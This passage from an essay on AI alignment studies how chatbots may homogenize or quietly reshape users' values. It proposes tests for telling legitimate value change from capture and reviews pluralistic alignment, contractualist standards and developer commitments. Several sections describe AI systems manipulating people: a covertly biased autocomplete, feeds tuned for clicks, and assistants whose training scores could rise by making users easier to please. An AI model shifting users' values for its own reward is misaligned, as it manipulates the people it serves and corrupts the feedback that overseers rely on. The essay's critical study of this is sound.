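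Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno derive a testable prediction from these conditions. Homogenization should be greatest where a few models dominate, their advice is similar, and users have little access to other expertise. It should be weaker where models are diverse, or where people can easily challenge the advice or have other ways to decide. By this reasoning, someone who can also ask a doctor, a lawyer and many friends is less exposed than someone who relies on a chatbot because they can't afford other advice. The people whose values change most might then be those with the least say in how companies set the alignment target.

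According to the same paper, a company would have difficulty breaking the loop by cleaning its data. Training AI systems repeatedly on AI-written text can degrade them, and companies can guard against this by keeping older text, filtering out machine-written text and paying people to write more. These measures would not remove any influence that AI had already had on the people doing the writing.

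## How to tell success from capture

If a chatbot and its users agree more every year, the chatbot may have adapted to the users' values, or the users may have adopted the chatbot's. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) describes a similar difference between a man shopping from a list and a detective who follows him and writes down what he buys. If the shopper's basket does not match his list, he should change the basket, but if the detective's list does not match the basket, the detective should change the list. Once both have corrected their mistakes, nobody can tell from the lists and the basket what had to be changed. Approval scores likewise do not show whether the chatbot or its users changed, so telling success from capture requires evidence about how they came to agree.

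### Five tests of a change in values

The most direct test is to ask people beforehand. A company could tell the woman that people who discuss family decisions with its chatbot end up giving their careers a little more weight, and ask whether she minds. The chatbot has not yet influenced her, so her answer is her own. But people cannot always judge a change before they have been through it. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that nobody can know in advance what being a parent will be like for them, partly because having a child changes what people care about. Someone who loves travel and sleep might not want to give up both for a child, yet be glad of the change after having one.

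Asking people afterwards avoids this problem, because they have now lived with the change. But members of a successful cult are also glad they joined. In 1991, the philosopher John Christman proposed a stricter test, which is whether the person would have resisted the change if she had paid attention to how it was happening. A convert might stop being glad if he learned that the cult had deliberately kept him short of sleep and away from his family. The test fails if the cult has also changed what he thinks of such methods.

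A third test is whether the change came through reasons the person could examine, which is close to Mill's demand for a free comparison of opinions. Someone who hears evidence against a conspiracy theory can check that evidence and reject it. However, people also come to love a child, or a kind of music, without any argument. An AI can also give excellent reasons for one side and none for the other. Each reason would survive examination, so the person would also need a way to find out what the AI had left out.

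Reversibility is a useful test because people make mistakes. If other ways of living stay available and a person can go back, a bad change does limited damage, and nobody has to decide in advance which values are right. But some good changes are hard to undo, such as emigrating or becoming a parent. A person may also sensibly agree to something that is dangerous to stop halfway, such as crossing a rope bridge. And an alternative can be available but of little use, like a setting that few users open.

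A final test is whether the influencer gained from the change in values. Judges similarly recuse themselves from cases in which they have a financial interest, without anyone having to prove bias. The test is practical because researchers can inspect a training objective more easily than a user's mind. But it can give the wrong answer. A language school profits when its students fall in love with Italian, which isn't capture, and a sincere missionary who does capture someone may earn nothing from the conversion. For AI, it is more useful to ask more narrowly whether changing people's values would raise the score that the developer trains the system to maximise.

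### Self-determination

Nora Ammann, an AI alignment researcher, has developed an account of legitimate value change that draws mainly on the ideas behind the tests of reasons and reversibility. It concerns how a change comes about, not whether the new values are good. Ammann takes the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where a fair election can be legitimate even if the worse candidate wins. In her account, a change in values is more legitimate the more the person directs it and the better they can slow, stop or redirect it.

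Three people in Ammann's examples come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening until he enjoys it. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley sees many jazz videos in a recommender system's feed and becomes obsessed. All three end up with the same taste, so the taste cannot explain why Daniel's change seems fine and Elsa's does not.

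Ammann leaves Finley's case undecided. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but Finley did not set out to explore jazz, and the company designed the feed to make money. The feed may also have been hard to stop watching.

Daniel's case shows how a person can direct a change without a full argument for it. He could not yet say what was good about jazz. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls a reason like his *proleptic*, meaning it rests on an inkling of a value that the person hopes to understand better.

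Ammann offers this account as a starting point and wants to test it on parenting and education. These are hard cases because children do not direct their own upbringing, yet few people think every upbringing is illegitimate. The account also rules out some changes that many people would welcome. Ammann accepts that it would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless everyone involved could back out of the process.

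Keeping everyone's values as they are would not count as success either. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, the abstract of a workshop talk, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones. A government that stopped its citizens from exploring new ways of life would be authoritarian even if it never told them what to value.

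### How simple measures crowd out richer values

Ammann's explanation of how AI could prevent legitimate change draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who studies what happens when people adopt simple, explicit versions of their values. For example, a student who cares about learning notices good teachers, surprising books and arguments after class. Her grades are only a rough guide to what she values. If she starts to judge her education by them, she pays more attention to what they record and less to everything else. She then has fewer experiences that could remind her that grades leave out curiosity and wisdom, and she comes to value the grades themselves.

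Explicit measures are still useful. Grades, for example, help a school compare a student's work in mathematics with her work in history. But grades are easy to compare because they leave out detail, and some of that detail matters.

AI could make this problem worse by applying explicit measures more thoroughly. Suppose a company sorts job applications by a fixed list of criteria. A human reader might see an unusual applicant and realise that the company had forgotten to list something it wanted. A system that applies the list perfectly would reject the applicant, and the company would never find out what it had left out. Similarly, an assistant that suggests hobbies to fit a man's known tastes makes him less likely to discover new tastes.

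An assistant could also make people more alike without persuading them of anything. Suppose a woman shows her love for her father by asking his opinion, and her brother shows his by repairing the house. If both use an assistant that counts hours of contact with him, both may start trying to increase the hours. They would then be easy for the assistant to satisfy. They would probably endorse the change, because they would have stopped noticing what the count leaves out.

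One remedy is to record why people hold a value. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes Edelman and colleagues' distinction between thin and thick values. A thin value has little or no justification attached, while a thick one includes reasons it should be a norm. Developers who rely on thin values risk adopting norms that arose from manipulation, addiction or unequal power. If the assistant had recorded that the siblings wanted their father to feel respected and safe, they could see when more hours no longer helped.

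### Four cases

The table applies the five tests to typical versions of four systems. Most entries are judgments, because experiments have measured only a few of these properties.

| Test | AI mediator | Covertly biased autocomplete | Feed tuned for clicks | Assistant whose default tone spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement beforehand | Likely, since people chose to join a discussion | Unlikely | Unclear | Unclear, since nobody asks |
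| Endorsement afterwards | Likely | Likely, unless people learn of the bias | Mixed | Likely |
| Reasons people can examine | Mostly | The suggestions, but not the slant | The posts, but not the ranking | Few |
| A way back | Yes | In principle | Partly | For individuals, but perhaps not for everyone together |
| Gain for the influencer | Not from which side wins | Yes, if someone wanted the slant | Yes | Not directly |

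The mediator does best. Its weakness is that participants could not easily see how it turned their opinions into a statement. Publishing the rule it used, in terms they could understand, would fix much of this problem.

The autocomplete does badly on every test except endorsement afterwards. Most participants in the experiments thought the suggestions were balanced, so they had no reason to regret a change they had not noticed. Warning people did not reduce the effect, so people can have the information they need to examine an influence and still be unable to resist it. The test of reasons should therefore measure what people can do with the information as well as whether they have it.

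The clearest warning sign of capture by the feed is that the company benefits. The feed's influence is harder to undo than it looks, since users of X who turned off the algorithm kept following the accounts it had led them to. Such capture may also divide users instead of making them more alike.

The assistant's default tone is the hardest case to judge. Suppose a popular chatbot answers every personal question in the same calm, therapeutic manner and often recommends setting boundaries. Nobody at the company planned to spread this way of speaking. After some years, many users talk to their relatives this way, some have begun to think of family duty mainly as a question of boundaries, and most say they are happier.

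### Slow change that everyone approves of

The two tests of endorsement can give opposite results depending on the period they cover. Suppose the brother starts at −1 on the scale from family duty to personal ambition, and the assistant moves him 0.05 towards 0 each year. At any time, he accepts a change of up to 0.2 from his current values. If a researcher asks him every year about the change in the year ahead and in the year just past, he approves of both each time. But after 20 years he has reached 0 and moved five times as far as he would have accepted at the start.

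The other tests are inconclusive. There was hardly any argument to examine, and the company did not intend to benefit, although its users may now be easier to please. The brother could have stopped using the assistant at any time, but if everyone around him had changed too, few people would still have shared his old outlook.

Not every change of this kind is capture. In the late 1960s, Swedes largely stopped addressing one another by title and began using the informal *du*. Few of them had weighed arguments about it, and few would want to go back. But a change isn't acceptable just because people endorse it afterwards. If it were, a company could change its users as much as it liked by going slowly enough.

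A better approach is to give less weight to approval from people the system has influenced and more to approval from people it hasn't. If families who never used the assistant heard how its users now treat their parents and thought it an improvement, that would be better evidence than the users' satisfaction. It would not be conclusive, since outsiders have prejudices too. Outsiders also become harder to find as the assistant spreads.

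A company could also keep old answers and mix them with new ones to check whether its raters have changed. Suppose raters gave the original model's answers an average of 6.0 out of 10. Five years later, raters give a new model's answers 7.2, but they give the old answers 6.8. The change in the raters accounts for 0.8 of the 1.2-point rise, or two thirds of the apparent improvement. The comparison would not show whether AI had changed the raters, but the company would know not to treat the whole rise as progress in alignment.

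### Three kinds of pluralistic alignment

Designers can avoid some of these problems by building systems that do not favour one set of values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes three ways to do this.

An *Overton pluralistic* model presents the range of reasonable answers. It is named after the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as acceptable in public debate. The model would show the woman the case for going home, the case for keeping her job and perhaps some compromises. Seeing these answers helps people examine reasons, but somebody has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include.

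A *steerable* model answers from a perspective that the user or developer chooses, such as a religious tradition. It can serve the siblings without moving either towards the other's views. But it may entrench their views if it only repeats them. People who don't choose a perspective also still get the default.

A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 60% of people would advise the woman to go home, 60% of the model's replies would give that advice. This is useful for simulating a survey but odd for advising someone, because the answer she got would depend on chance. The model would also repeat popular mistakes. Sorensen and colleagues found evidence that standard alignment training can make models worse at matching a population's answers.

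A model could pass a test of answer diversity perfectly while its users became much more alike. Suppose that each time a user asks about family duty, her view moves a tenth of the way towards the reply, and that the replies have the same spread as the population's original views but are unrelated to her own. If nothing else influences people, the variance of their values eventually falls to about 5% of its original level, because each person has heard so many different answers that she ends up near their average. Steering would prevent this convergence, because each user would keep hearing replies from her own part of the spread.

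### Agreed standards in place of preferences

A more radical proposal is to stop treating preferences as the alignment target. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences are evidence about what matters to people, not what AI should maximise. An AI system should instead meet standards that suit its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should do what a good assistant does.

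Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant is unsure what the user wants and does not pretend to know which of two very different options is better. It lets the user's values develop without manipulating or restricting them, and it respects other people. They add that companies already use standards more than their language suggests. Labellers in RLHF usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they personally want it.

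This standard makes capture less rewarding. If a chatbot taught the woman to enjoy flattery, her higher ratings would not make it a better assistant. But the standard relies on a distinction between helping values develop and manipulating them, so it still needs something like the five tests.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a *contractualist* approach, in which the people a system affects negotiate its standards. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a model that could produce copyrighted stories. Averaging their preferences would favour building it, but a fair agreement might give copyright holders a veto. If people cannot agree, each group can use its own system, provided it has little effect on others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is more realistic than one AI that serves humanity's combined preferences, which they fear would end in a "tyranny of creator values".

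This weakens the technical case for narrowing, because people can agree on rules for a system without agreeing on how to live. But the people negotiating those rules may already have used AI for years. Li also warns that participatory methods put the work on communities, and that the results may depend on how well each community can organise a discussion.

### Limits on how AI shapes preferences

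In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran propose governing how preferences form. They divide preferences into four layers: passing wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of a person's identity, and broad values. The AI would try to increase a person's well-being, which it can only estimate, while staying within five limits.

| Limit | What the system must avoid |
|---|---|
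| Inner coherence | Setting the layers of a person's preferences against one another |
| Reflective endorsement | Leading her down a path that she would later wish had been different |
| Bounded influence | Moving her preferences too far or too fast compared with a baseline |
| Epistemic integrity | Making the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Closing off her options when it is unsure what she wants |

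These limits cover endorsement afterwards, reversibility, and part of the test of reasons. They don't cover whether the influencer gains, although making well-being the goal instead of approval scores should remove some of the incentive to influence people for gain.

The formula for bounded influence handles slow change better than a yearly survey would. At each step, it measures how far a person is from where they would have been under the baseline, and it adds up these distances. If the brother would otherwise have stayed at −1, his drift of 0.05 a year adds up to 10.5 over 20 years. A sudden one-unit shift that he reversed a year later would add only 1.

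However, the limits apply to one person at a time, and Kanwal and Tran recognise that groups whose members influence one another are harder to model. A company that applied the formula to its average user could miss narrowing completely. If the siblings moved from +1 and −1 to 0, their average would stay at 0, so the measured influence would be zero. Protecting diversity would require a separate limit on how much the system may reduce the spread of values.

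Kanwal and Tran also distinguish what an AI does from how designers present it, which includes how the AI frames options and asks for information. A default tone falls largely under presentation, so a company could test several tones on randomly chosen users and compare the effects. Kanwal and Tran argue that safeguards should become stricter as a system gains influence. By that principle, a companion that remembers years of conversations needs much stricter ones than a spelling checker.

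### What developers have promised

OpenAI's current commitments mostly concern the individual user. In October 2026, the company made human agency one of the five values behind its Model Spec (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

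The document also warns that a model undermines agency if it "privately decides what someone “really” wants, or what future society should choose" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). For example, the model may suggest that a user reconsider an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide as her decision. This rules out acting on the kind of private estimate that coherent extrapolated volition requires.

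Two other provisions of the Spec affect convergence. OpenAI has retired most of its detailed guidance on style so that the model can adapt to what people prefer, which should make it harder for one default tone to spread. The model should also answer objectively by default. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one just because they might like to hear it. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

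Anthropic addresses diversity across society more directly in the January 2026 version of *Claude's Constitution*. The company asks Claude to be wary of making the world more uniform. It also asks Claude to be careful about promoting its own views, because a system that talks to so many people can influence society far more than one person could. The document covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says some of its specialised models do not fully fit it.

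These commitments have the advantage of not using an approval score as their standard. But a model could respect every user's agency in each conversation and still have a default that millions of people gradually adopt. To find out whether it was keeping a promise about diversity, a company would have to track how diverse its users' values were over time and compare that with the diversity among similar people who used other systems or none.

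### Is preserving diversity also steering?

A company that tries to preserve diversity has to make value judgments about which differences matter, whose views to include and how much diversity to aim for. If it trains a model to match the opinions of 2026, it gives that year's proportions an unjustified special status.

Preserving differences can also be unfair to individuals. An assistant that gives the brother mostly traditional answers helps hold him to his earlier values, so society might stay diverse only because its members found it harder to change their minds.

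Designers cannot avoid this problem by doing nothing. Kanwal and Tran argue that systems that structure people's interactions are never neutral, and that non-intervention is a poor baseline where people's preferences already reflect discrimination or addiction. Written principles do not remove the problem either. Pourdavood notes that particular groups write AI constitutions, so the models may reflect those groups' cultures, perhaps including their idea of diversity.

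The objection applies more strongly to fixing the proportion of people who hold each view than to keeping alternatives available. A library that stocks books on many religions influences its readers, but less than one that assigns each reader a religion to keep the numbers steady. An assistant can let the brother see other views, choose a perspective and change his mind without aiming for a set number of traditional brothers. If most people then came to agree, the designers would have no reason to stop them.

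Even so, some alternatives last only while enough people practise them. Unlike a book, which can still be read after fifty years on a shelf, a language or a way of caring for old people at home can be lost when too few people keep it up. Keeping such alternatives alive may take support, such as money for schools or for families who look after their parents. That support is also a form of steering, but a public body can provide it openly, and voters can debate and reverse it.
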